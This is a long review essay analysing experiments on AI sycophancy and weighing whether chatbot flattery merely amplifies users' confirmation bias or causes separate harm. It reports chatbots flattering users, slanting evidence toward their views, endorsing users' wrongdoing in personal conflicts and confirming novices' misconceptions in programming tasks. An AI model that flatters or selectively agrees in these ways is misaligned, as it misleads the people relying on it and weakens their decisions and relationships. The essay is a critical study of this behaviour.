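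The game therefore provides good evidence for ignoring a person's guess but weak evidence for contradicting it. One possible reason is that 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still fits "even numbers going up in equal steps", so a player can replace one narrow rule with another. A random sequence such as 14-2-30 would rule out both.

Players also dropped out at different rates. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Repeated wrong guesses may have discouraged players, and if those who left were doing badly, the random group's success rate is too high. But dropout can't explain the largest gaps. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would be about 24%, still four times the rate with the unmodified chatbot. If everyone without a final rating had kept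 the same confidence throughout, the average fall in confidence would still have been about 48 points.

Batista and Griffiths also report that the unmodified chatbot was statistically equivalent to the confirming one. But their test allowed a difference of up to 11.3 points in confidence, which is more than the confirming chatbot's whole effect. The safer conclusion is that ordinary GPT-5.1 made people slightly surer and that few of them found the rule. This may not be flattery in the usual sense. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that the model may have treated a person's guess as a request for examples that fit it.

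More seriously for the dispute between the accounts, no group chose its own sequences. Given how Wason's participants tested their guesses, people playing alone against an honest scorekeeper might have done as badly as the confirming group. The experiment shows that a chatbot that follows a person's guess leaves her worse informed than one that ignores it, but not that she would have found better evidence herself. A defender of the confirmation-bias account could say that the chatbot merely did her one-sided testing for her.

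### Facts and validation in political conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, on opinions that people care about more than whether three numbers have to be even. Hedrih (2026) describes the first experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In it, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, discussed the subject briefly with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. Some talked to a sycophantic version instructed to affirm their view, some to a disagreeable version instructed to question it, and some to the unmodified model. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about owning dogs and cats.

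*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's. These are small shifts after one short conversation. They also differ from the errors in the number game, because a more extreme opinion about gun control is not necessarily less accurate.

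A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested which part of sycophancy changes people's attitudes. Rathje and colleagues split both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that did not. One sycophantic chatbot might tell a supporter of gun control that her view was thoughtful and well reasoned, while the other might tell her that several studies supported it.

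When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots supplied no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made people enjoy the conversation more. If the office worker is like their participants, the list of signs of credit-taking would convince her more than the compliment on her perceptiveness, though the compliment would add more to her enjoyment of the chat.

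This is the most direct test so far of facts against validation, but it is less decisive than it sounds. Finding a significant gap between one pair of chatbots but not the other does not prove that the two gaps differ. Disagreement also accounts for part of the gap between the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, including nearly half of it in the first experiment.

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. This looks like confirmation bias in judging sources, much like the hostile media bias. The disagreeable chatbots still made people less extreme and less certain, so people evidently gave some weight to arguments from a source they considered biased.

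People also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose them over the disagreeable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found no preference for a more sycophantic chatbot over an ordinary one. The two findings are compatible if people avoid a chatbot that keeps challenging them but do not particularly seek out one that flatters them more than usual.

### Ordinary chatbots and disagreeable ones

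Few companies sell a chatbot with instructions to affirm every political opinion, so the unmodified model matters more in practice. Rathje and colleagues expected GPT-4o to make attitudes more extreme without special instructions, but Iyer reports that it did not do so significantly in the gun control experiment. That result contrasts with the number game, in which unmodified GPT-5.1 did about as badly as a chatbot designed to confirm.

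The task may explain the difference. One short sequence must either fit the player's guess or break it, but a conversation about gun control has room for arguments on both sides. The experiments also used different models. Neither varied both the model and the task, so these explanations remain guesses.

Ordinary chatbots can slant their evidence even when they have room for both sides, although the slant did not measurably harden opinions about gun control. In its first replies, the ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more arguments for the side the user's message favoured in 24 of 30 decisions, and more against it in only two. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok that used invented political personas, also documents a pattern of chatbots adopting the user's framing.

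Chatbots that disagree with people seem to change more minds than chatbots that agree. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song and colleagues (2026) found some change of opinion in 59% of people who talked to an opposing chatbot, compared with 33% for a reinforcing chatbot and 31% for a balanced one. People also trusted the opposing chatbot least. Part of the difference in opinion change may arise because people who already agree with a chatbot have less room to move towards its view.

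Some people with strong views may be exceptions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that tried to persuade them. After reading the conversations, the researchers suggest that participants with more extreme opinions may have held their views more firmly when the chatbot disagreed, though they say this needs further testing. The survey experiments by Guess and Coppock found no such backlash.

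### Agreeable in manner, persuasive in content

Rathje and colleagues instructed their chatbots to agree or disagree. *The AI's Poker Face*, the experiment on spoken conversations about feminism, shows what happens when a chatbot is agreeable in manner but argues for one side. Its 616 British participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model either had no assigned position or was instructed to maintain one of the two sides. A control group recorded their own views without talking to it.

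With no assigned position, GPT-4o moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" compared with the control group. It moved them 0.96 points that way when told to hold that position, and 0.38 points the other way when told to hold the opposite one.

A second AI model checked the transcripts for sycophancy, which the researchers defined as reinforcing the user's opinion while avoiding any real challenge. Softening a disagreement until it had no force also counted. By this definition, GPT-4o was sycophantic in 98% of the conversations where it had no assigned position. But average opinion on feminism moved in one direction, and the effect was stronger on people who had initially leaned the other way. If the model's agreeableness had caused the change, supporters and critics should have moved further apart.

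The researchers also compared sycophantic conversations with the rest and found no link to opinion change (p = .839). This comparison could have missed a real effect, because if flattery hardened everyone's views, the two sides would move in opposite directions and the shifts would cancel out. So they checked whether the link depended on people's initial opinions. It did not depend on them significantly, and the estimate was slightly in the direction of moderation.

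People rated the sycophantic conversations 1.7 points more persuasive, although their opinions had not changed more. They also felt more positive and thought the model's views were closer to their own.

These comparisons are weaker than the ones between assigned positions, because the experiment assigned positions but not sycophancy. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, and those may have been unusual in other ways. For example, a user who argued with the model could have made it both less agreeable and less persuasive. The assigned positions did change opinions, but they changed the model's whole argument, including how often it introduced new facts or examples. It introduced them in 98% of conversations on the "not far enough" side and 88% on the "too far" side. The "not far enough" side, which was more persuasive, may also have had better arguments.

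### Novices with a problem to solve

Unlike political opinions, repairs to a faulty computer program can be marked right or wrong. For *Invisible Saboteurs*, researchers asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two prediction programs, each with four planted mistakes. One program was meant to identify people with high incomes, but its data contained ten people in one income group for every one in the other. A program trained on such data can be right about 91% of the time by always predicting the larger group. A beginner might see that figure and decide that nothing was wrong.

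Each student used one chatbot that supported their misconceptions and another that corrected them. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes from a separate model about what the student had misunderstood. The researchers varied whether the chatbots agreed with the student but tried to keep their tone the same, so even the correcting chatbot could open by calling something a great idea. When a student had no misconception, both chatbots were supposed to behave the same way.

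When students used the agreeable chatbot, they corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and did worse at repairing the programs. They still rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

Both chatbots were friendly, so praise probably doesn't explain the gap. But 24 people is a small sample, even when each person tries both versions. The agreeable chatbot also endorsed false claims, whereas the confirming chatbot in the number game only selected true examples. The model that wrote the correcting chatbot's notes had seen the solutions, and an ordinary chatbot without them might have missed some of the misconceptions. Every student used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the agreeable one left them worse off than no chatbot.

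### Who chose the facts?

The experiments used different tasks and kinds of agreement, but each suggests that the content of the replies is the main influence on beliefs, as does the experiment on ranked-choice voting. Vennemeyer and colleagues could separate praise from agreement inside the models, and the two also seem to have largely separate effects on users.

This supports the confirmation-bias account, because one-sided facts can also come from a slanted search, as they did in Leung and Urminsky's experiments. If praise, which no search engine offers, had caused most of the effect, flattery would have had a clear harm of its own.

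But the participants' habits were presumably similar across the groups, so the difference in what they believed afterwards came from the model rather than from their own searching. Two players could type the same guess and get 8-10-12 from one chatbot and 2-8-14 from another. Similarly, two supporters of gun control could be shown opposite evidence.

The results are therefore evidence against the view that AI flattery is only confirmation bias. They are weaker evidence that a chatbot does more harm than a biased search, because no group did its own searching.

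These experiments do help answer whether real users discount a flatterer's evidence, which the mathematical models left open. Most of the novices did not notice the agreement, and the political participants thought the chatbot that took their side was unbiased. Both groups were closer to the naive user in the simulations than to the informed one. In politics, though, the failure to notice bias may itself be confirmation bias, since people readily saw bias in the chatbot that disagreed with them. The model selected the facts, and the users' own leaning may have kept them from noticing. The amplifier account describes this kind of combination, but none of these experiments tested for an interaction.

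Praise could still matter over a longer period. If validation makes a conversation enjoyable, it may bring the office worker back to the same source of one-sided facts every evening. An experiment with a single conversation would measure how much people enjoyed it but not whether they came back. If a developer removed the compliments but didn't change which facts the chatbot presents, the chatbot might become less pleasant but not much less misleading.

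Flattery could also change people's beliefs about themselves, not only their opinions about guns or feminism. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to see themselves as better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Facts and praise are harder to separate with such beliefs, because a chatbot that calls the office worker perceptive is also giving her evidence, however poor, that she is.

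## Affirming the user's conduct and character

Suppose that in a team meeting, the office worker accuses her colleague of stealing her work. That evening she writes to the chatbot, "I think I did something wrong." It answers that she did what was right for her and that speaking up took courage. In this case of social sycophancy, the chatbot affirms her conduct by contradicting her own judgment of it.

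Confirmation bias explains this exchange poorly. She believed she had behaved badly, so confirmation bias should have made her look for reasons to apologise and doubt the reassurance. If she accepts the reassurance, she does so despite that bias. Her message also leaned towards guilt, so it did not steer the chatbot towards reassuring her.

Self-serving reasoning, the tendency to favour conclusions that make oneself look good, fits this kind of flattery better than confirmation bias does. Cheng and colleagues point out that people value seeing themselves as generous and moral, which makes them likely to seek out conversations that support that view. When someone in a quarrel thinks she was right, both biases lead her to prefer flattery. If she suspects she was wrong, confirmation bias leads her to prefer criticism, but self-serving reasoning still leads her to prefer flattery.

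A defender of the confirmation-bias account could reply that the user also believes she is a decent person, and that the chatbot confirmed that deeper belief. That may be true, but it makes the account very hard to test, because if she had accepted criticism instead, the defender could say that it confirmed her belief that she had done wrong. A better reply is that she may not have meant what she typed, because people sometimes confess in the hope that someone will disagree.

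Self-serving reasoning is a human bias too, so the example alone does not prove that the chatbot causes separate harm. Experimenters could learn more by recruiting people who already think they wronged someone, then having the chatbot tell half that they did and half that they did not. If confirmation bias shapes how they read the reply, they should accept the criticism and resist the reassurance. Cheng and colleagues did not run this test, because their participants rated their own conduct only after the AI had replied.

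### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature. GPT-4o classified whether replies to the advice requests and the harmful-action statements endorsed the action.

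Cheng and colleagues' best-known result, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, is easy to misread as a relative increase. Scientific American reported it as "49 percent more likely". Humans endorsed the user in 39% of the advice cases, while the appendix to the October 2025 preprint lists rates of 77% to 94% for the models, with an average of 87%. The gap is therefore about 48 percentage points, and the models endorsed users 2.2 times as often as humans did. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at about 58%.

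The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also describes the gap for individual models in percentage points. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49% covers both the advice requests, where the gap was 48 points, and the Reddit posts, where it was 51. The 49% could not be a relative increase on the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

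These rates count only replies that took an explicit stance. On the advice requests, the researchers excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies, and about two-thirds of the human ones, because GPT-4o had classed them as neutral or only implicitly approving. Excluding them was reasonable because two trained annotators agreed 84% of the time about explicit approval and disapproval, but only 49% of the time when they used all four categories.

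Counting every reply in the preprint's table makes the gap in approval smaller. Models openly endorsed the user in about 25% of replies and humans in about 12%. The gap in criticism is larger, with humans openly declining to endorse the user in 19% of replies and models in only 3%. Someone who takes a personal problem to a chatbot will often get no verdict, but she is much less likely to hear that she is in the wrong than if she had asked a person.

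The size of the gap also depends on which humans the models are compared with. The human advice came from professional columnists and highly rated Reddit comments, and a popular comment may be harsher than anything a friend would say. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a similar objection in a letter to the journal *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng wrote that humans flatter too and that such baselines may not capture real social life. Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that they had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. Their result also held with the judgments of paid online workers as the baseline. They leave open whether close friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers do.

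The human rate on the Reddit posts had to be 0%, because the researchers took only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models cleared the writer in 51% of these cases on average, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. Tossing a coin would clear 50%, so the average doesn't show whether the models flatter users or just judge poorly. Poor judgment would also lead them to condemn many writers whom the community had cleared, which flattery would not.

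Another way to tell flattery from confirmation bias is to present a chatbot with both sides of the same conflict. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) did this with 1,591 conflicts. The chatbot told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 25% of the conflicts under its ordinary settings, 63% when instructed to be strongly sycophantic, and 19% when instructed to be objective. Some of these judgments may be fair, since sometimes nobody is to blame. But the conflicts were the same in all three conditions, so the rise to 63% came from the model.

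The models' average endorsement rate for the harmful actions was 47%. This figure has no human comparison, and the typical model took an explicit stance on only about a fifth of the statements. Many of the statements were single sentences without context, such as "I get a little drunk before I see her, I have to." It is hard to say what a good reply to that would be.

### What affirmation did to people in conflicts

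Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the narrator of one of four Reddit conflicts. In one of these conflicts, the narrator tells relatives about a pregnancy while visiting a brother whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Reddit users had judged all four narrators to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had judged that they were not. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version rewritten to agree with Reddit. In the third experiment, people chatted for eight rounds with an affirming or a disapproving version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own past.

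The table shows how much higher or lower the affirmed group scored than the criticised group. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source label varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feeling in the right** | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| **Willingness to repair** | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
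| **Trust in its competence** | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| **Trust in its integrity** | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| **Wish to return** | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, affirmed participants felt 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right across the three experiments, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. Half of the affirmed participants apologised or admitted fault in messages they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with three-quarters of those told they were wrong.

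The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the users' own bias cannot explain these gaps. The effect on how right people felt was about twice as large in the first experiment, where they had no history with anyone in the story, as in the live chats about their own lives. People evidently don't need a prior leaning to be affected. But the texts and procedures also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a personal stake makes people more or less susceptible.

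The gaps between the flattering and critical chatbots include the effect of the criticism. In the live chats, the "non-sycophantic" AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Its verdict was set before the user typed anything, just as the flatterer's was. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a case, so this chatbot must have been unfair to some people. Cheng and colleagues warn that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice, but they couldn't test this without a control group that had no chat.

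The affirming chatbot was realistic. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both models endorsed users at rates much closer to the affirming chatbot's than to the disapproving one's.

The affirming version also suggested considering the other person's point of view much less often than the disapproving version, in fewer than 10% of its replies. The office worker would hear that she was brave, but not how the accusation might have felt to her colleague. This resembles the one-sided evidence in the number game and the political conversations, so the omission could account for part of the effect. However, the researchers did not vary the omission separately from the verdict, and their analysis of it was exploratory.

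Participants trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again, but evidence is mixed on whether users want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give. The kind of flattery may matter. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots. Its Excitement component was associated with favourable impressions of the AI, but its Obsequiousness component was not.

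### Warm or machine-like, human or AI

The first experiment varied the tone as well as the verdict. Participants read either a warm, informal reply that began "Hey there" or a plainer one with the same message. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. For how right people felt, warmth changed the 2.07-point effect of affirmation by an estimated −0.07 points, with a plausible range from −0.51 to +0.38, so most of the effect would remain even at the low end of that range.

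This suggests that people responded to the content of the reply, but that content included praise. The plain version still told the narrator who had announced the pregnancy that they had been thoughtful and had handled things cautiously. The experiment removed only the chattiness, so it cannot show whether people responded to the praise, the verdict or the arguments.

The second experiment kept the plain replies, but some participants were told that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, rating it about 1.1 points lower for integrity and 0.56 points lower for competence. However, the label did not significantly change how far affirmation swayed them.

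A human who sent the same words might therefore have done the same harm. But AI had produced all of the text, so the experiment tested only the effect of what people believed about its source. The supposed human was also a stranger with nothing to gain, unlike an employee praising a boss. With samples of this size, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference between the labels.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels on live conversations in a larger experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the affirming chatbot. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything they measured, probably because people already knew it. Other banners added a warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. These lowered trust,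 but did not reliably make people feel less in the right or more willing to make amends.

The title of that paper is a little too strong. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues decided to rule out a meaningful benefit only if the plausible range for the effect stayed below 0.15 standard deviations. The ranges for the two sycophancy warnings' effects on how much participants felt in the right reached 0.19 and 0.20, so a small protective effect remains possible.

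Believing that an adviser is objective may matter more than knowing whether it is a person or an AI. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. The influence could also run the other way, because people who had just accepted a verdict might then call its source objective. But affirmation is often hard to recognise. In an example from Stanford, a user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed. The model didn't say outright that the user was right, but replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

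### Human yes-men

The economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that employees have a reason to agree with their bosses when a firm judges their work subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model in simple terms. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and pays a worker to find out more. She can't check his answer against the truth, so she rewards him for coming close to her own estimate. This is reasonable at first, because careful research should usually come closer to her estimate than a guess would.

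The trouble starts when the worker learns what his manager thinks. Suppose she expects a product to sell 100 units a week, and his research points to 60. If he reports 90, he earns more and she becomes surer of her forecast. She thinks she has two independent estimates, but his is mostly based on hers.

The raters who help train chatbots are in a similar position when they can't check an answer and prefer the one that matches their own belief. In both cases, the judge rewards agreement because they know too little to reward accuracy, so the structural cause of AI flattery predates chatbots.

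*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that yes-men are not inevitable under this theory, because a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in Prendergast's position ought to hide her opinion until the worker has reported, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make theirs obvious. The office worker also makes her opinion obvious when she tells the chatbot her side before asking for its assessment.

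Prendergast's theory covers agreement with a boss's estimates. It applies much less to praise for the boss's character, which need not carry any information about the matter in hand. Fogg and Nass (1997) studied this kind of flattery in *Silicon sycophants*, long before today's chatbots. They had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or neutral feedback. Although people in the insincere-praise group knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done, they felt better, rated their own performance more highly and liked the computer more than those who got neutral feedback.

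That result does not fit the simulated users in the mathematical models, who are misled because they mistake agreement for evidence. Someone who knows that praise is unrelated to her work has no reason to treat it as evidence. Self-serving reasoning or simple pleasure is a more natural explanation. Fogg and Nass concluded that computer flattery works much as human flattery does, but their experiment had no human flatterer, and they relied on earlier research for that half of the comparison. With about 14 people in each group, they could detect only large effects. They also measured how people felt about themselves and the computer, not whether anyone made a worse decision.

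### What AI adds

If it makes little difference whether the words come from an AI or a person, the most obvious candidate for what is new is how often AI affirms users. But the human responses used for comparison came from columnists and strangers on Reddit. Nobody has made the same comparison with a user's friends or a manager's subordinates, who may be at least as agreeable as AI.

There is some evidence about constant availability, mostly on how people use AI. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they have "serious conversations" with AI instead of people, and nearly half of adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from it. These figures show that many people could be exposed to flattery, but not that it harms them. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a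 user interacts with a model, so constant availability might also make the flattery stronger.

The best evidence that AI flattery affects people's other relationships comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which includes a three-week study of a representative sample of Americans. By the end, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. Given a choice of chatbots with different styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

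A biased web search would be unlikely to cause this kind of harm, because a list of links doesn't make people feel understood. But the harm may not be unique to AI. A new friend who wrote back at any hour and always took the user's side might also make old friends seem like hard work, though the study had no such friend for comparison. Few people could find a friend like that, whereas a chatbot is cheap and keeps replying for as long as the user wants, which presumably matters. This is an inference, because no experiment has varied how cheap or easy flattery is to get while keeping its content the same.

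Another plausible difference is that nobody else takes part in the conversation. The psychologist Anat Perry, whose commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026) accompanied the Science paper, told Scientific American that disagreement with real people feels unpleasant but teaches us how to get along with them. A friend who had been at the team meeting could tell the office worker that her colleague looked close to tears, while the chatbot has only what she typed. But a human flatterer might not have been there either, and someone who uses a chatbot can still talk to her friends. Experimenters could test how much the absence of other people matters by letting some users of a flattering chatbot also hear from a person who knows the other side of the story.

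## Whether AI advice leaves people worse off than no advice

Whether the office worker is worse off for asking a chatbot depends on what she would have done otherwise. A flattering reply may be worse for her than talking to a thoughtful friend. But if she would have kept her suspicion to herself, even slanted advice might raise a point she had missed. Experiments that compare one chatbot with another can't show which of these situations is more common.

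### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The economists Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, who each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The set came from other economists' earlier research, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks likely to produce the result they expected. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or values, such as how much to pay for coffee or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Most of the decisions involved real money.

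After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Each person did three or four tasks in each of the three conditions. The sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions as the ordinary one, plus one line instructing it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. About half the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2.

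Only about 14% of participants edited the preset opening message, which stated their leaning, so differences in its wording can't explain much of any gap between the two chatbots.

Polarization in this experiment means the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. In one task, participants have $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers double the amount sent, but there is a 10% chance that the doubled money is lost. Before deciding, participants say whether they lean toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".

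Suppose that without a chat, people who lean toward generosity send $2.00 on average and the others send $1.00. After a chat, they send $1.90 and $1.10. (These amounts are invented.) The change in polarization is:

($1.90 − $2.00) − ($1.10 − $1.00) = −$0.20

If the chatbot had instead pushed each group further in the direction it already leaned, to $2.10 and $0.90, the result would have been +$0.20. To combine tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages, Conlon and Schwardmann divided each result by the standard deviation of choices among people who did not chat. If that standard deviation was $1 in the example, polarization fell by 0.20 standard deviations.

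This measure can detect a harm that a simple average would miss. In the example of the 100 personnel officers, the average belief stayed the same, but measuring the gap between the two groups would have shown them moving apart.

### Slanted advice and more moderate choices

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side. Yet it narrowed the gap between the two sides' choices by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap among people who decided alone. Both sides moved by about the same amount.

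The table compares each chatbot with no chat. Apart from the first row, the figures are in standard deviations.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Considerations on the user's side** | 62% | 77% |
| **Gap between the two sides' choices** | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| **Gap between the two sides' confidence** | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| **Size of errors on objective tasks** | −0.12 | −0.10 |
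| **Certainty on objective tasks** | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| **Certainty on subjective tasks** | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The more sycophantic chatbot lost nearly all of the moderating effect but did not make choices more polarized. Given the margin of error, it is unlikely to have increased polarization by more than about 0.04 standard deviations.

People who used the more flattering chatbot became surer that the right choice lay on the side they had started on, even though their choices were no more extreme than those of people who decided alone. Their gain in accuracy is also less certain than the table suggests. Adjusting for differences between people and tasks reduces it from 0.10 to 0.04, which could be due to chance, while the ordinary chatbot's gain stays at 0.12. The extra flattery may therefore have made people more confident without making them much more accurate, although the difference in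 accuracy between the two chatbots is uncertain.

Few specialists expected the main result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices. Of these researchers, 82.3% predicted that it would polarize those choices. Only 2.4% correctly predicted that it would moderate them even though sycophancy itself would polarize them.

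### How one-sided advice can moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its slant. Suppose someone leans toward sending the stranger a substantial amount because she wants to be generous. The chatbot gives her three reasons to send more and two to keep the money. She had already thought of all of them except the risk that the money might get lost. The advice is slanted toward what she already wanted to do, but the only new information in it is a reason to send less.

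The improvement in accuracy supports this explanation. It also counts against the idea that the chats merely made people's choices more random, because more random choices could narrow the gap but would not reduce errors. Extra time to think doesn't explain the result well either, because conversations with both chatbots lasted about three minutes and only the ordinary one clearly moderated choices.

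More flattery produced less moderation, which counts against another possible explanation, that obvious flattery made people suspicious and led them to reconsider. Across tasks and conversations, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattering language did. That comparison is correlational, but it is consistent with the experiments that separated facts from validation.

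### Where the result is weaker

The figure of 0.22 depends partly on three yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. If nearly everyone who leans toward cooperating would cooperate anyway, a chat can hardly widen the gap, but any change of mind will narrow it. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices for those three tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.14, which is still clearly different from zero.

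In 25 of the 30 tasks, the estimated effect was towards moderation. Ten of those effects were at least marginally significant, compared with one in the other direction, on the price of coffee. Chance alone would typically produce one or two such results in each direction across 30 tasks.

The evidence is weakest for moral decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, so they report moderation across both. But the estimate for moral tasks alone was −0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so the ordinary chatbot may have had no moderating effect on those tasks.

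The added instruction to flatter also mattered much more with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o. With GPT-5.2, it turned a moderating effect of 0.26 into a slight polarizing effect of 0.05, which could be chance. With GPT-4o, the moderating effect only shrank from 0.17 to 0.12. A newer model can evidently give better advice under ordinary instructions but lose more of that benefit when a developer tells it to flatter.

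The participants may also have used the advice unusually well. They had to answer comprehension questions first, and the researchers paid a bonus to the half whose conversations were most engaged and on topic. No group used a search engine, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot is better or worse than looking something up. No one appears to have published a reply to the paper or repeated the experiment.

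### What the experiment does to each account

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, and the more sycophantic one left the two sides 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. If confirmation bias explained this difference, the two chatbots should have had much the same effect on people with the same leaning who sent the same opening message. The result is good evidence that the model's agreement has an effect of its own.

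The result still gives the account some support. If slanted advice made people less one-sided, they had probably been neglecting the other side when they thought alone. For decisions like these, an ordinary chatbot's bias may be a smaller problem than people's own bias.

The evidence supports a narrower form of the separate-harm account. Extra agreement removed most of the moderating effect of an ordinary chatbot, but it did not make people's choices more polarized than no advice would have. This undercuts any claim that sycophantic AI generally leaves people worse off than no advice. It does not show that the level of sycophancy in existing chatbots is harmless, because no group used a balanced chatbot. Across tasks, each additional percentage point in the share of supporting considerations was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less moderation. If that pattern continued down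 to an even split, cutting the ordinary chatbot's share from 62% to 50% would add about 0.13 standard deviations to its moderating effect. This is an extrapolation, and more moderation is not necessarily better on subjective tasks.

The experiment does not test the amplifier account, since nearly everyone's opening message stated a leaning and no group asked balanced questions.

### Models on the market and what users want

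These results would be less reassuring if the ordinary chatbot were less sycophantic than most. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more considerations in favor of what the user was leaning toward than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the flattering version. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the increase could be due to chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to reach the flattering version's level.

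The comparison covers only first replies to strangers. Jain, Park and colleagues found that stored information about a user can make models more agreeable, so a chatbot with such information may be more sycophantic than this comparison suggests.

Users did not prefer the extra flattery either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The differences are tiny, but they give a company no reason to make its chatbot more flattering. People who used AI at least weekly also showed more moderation than those who used it less often, so there was no sign that frequent users were more easily led.

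In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6% of people chose a sycophantic chatbot, which seems to contradict this. But the alternatives were a neutral chatbot and a challenging one, both less agreeable than the chatbots people normally use. People may like about as much agreement as they already get.

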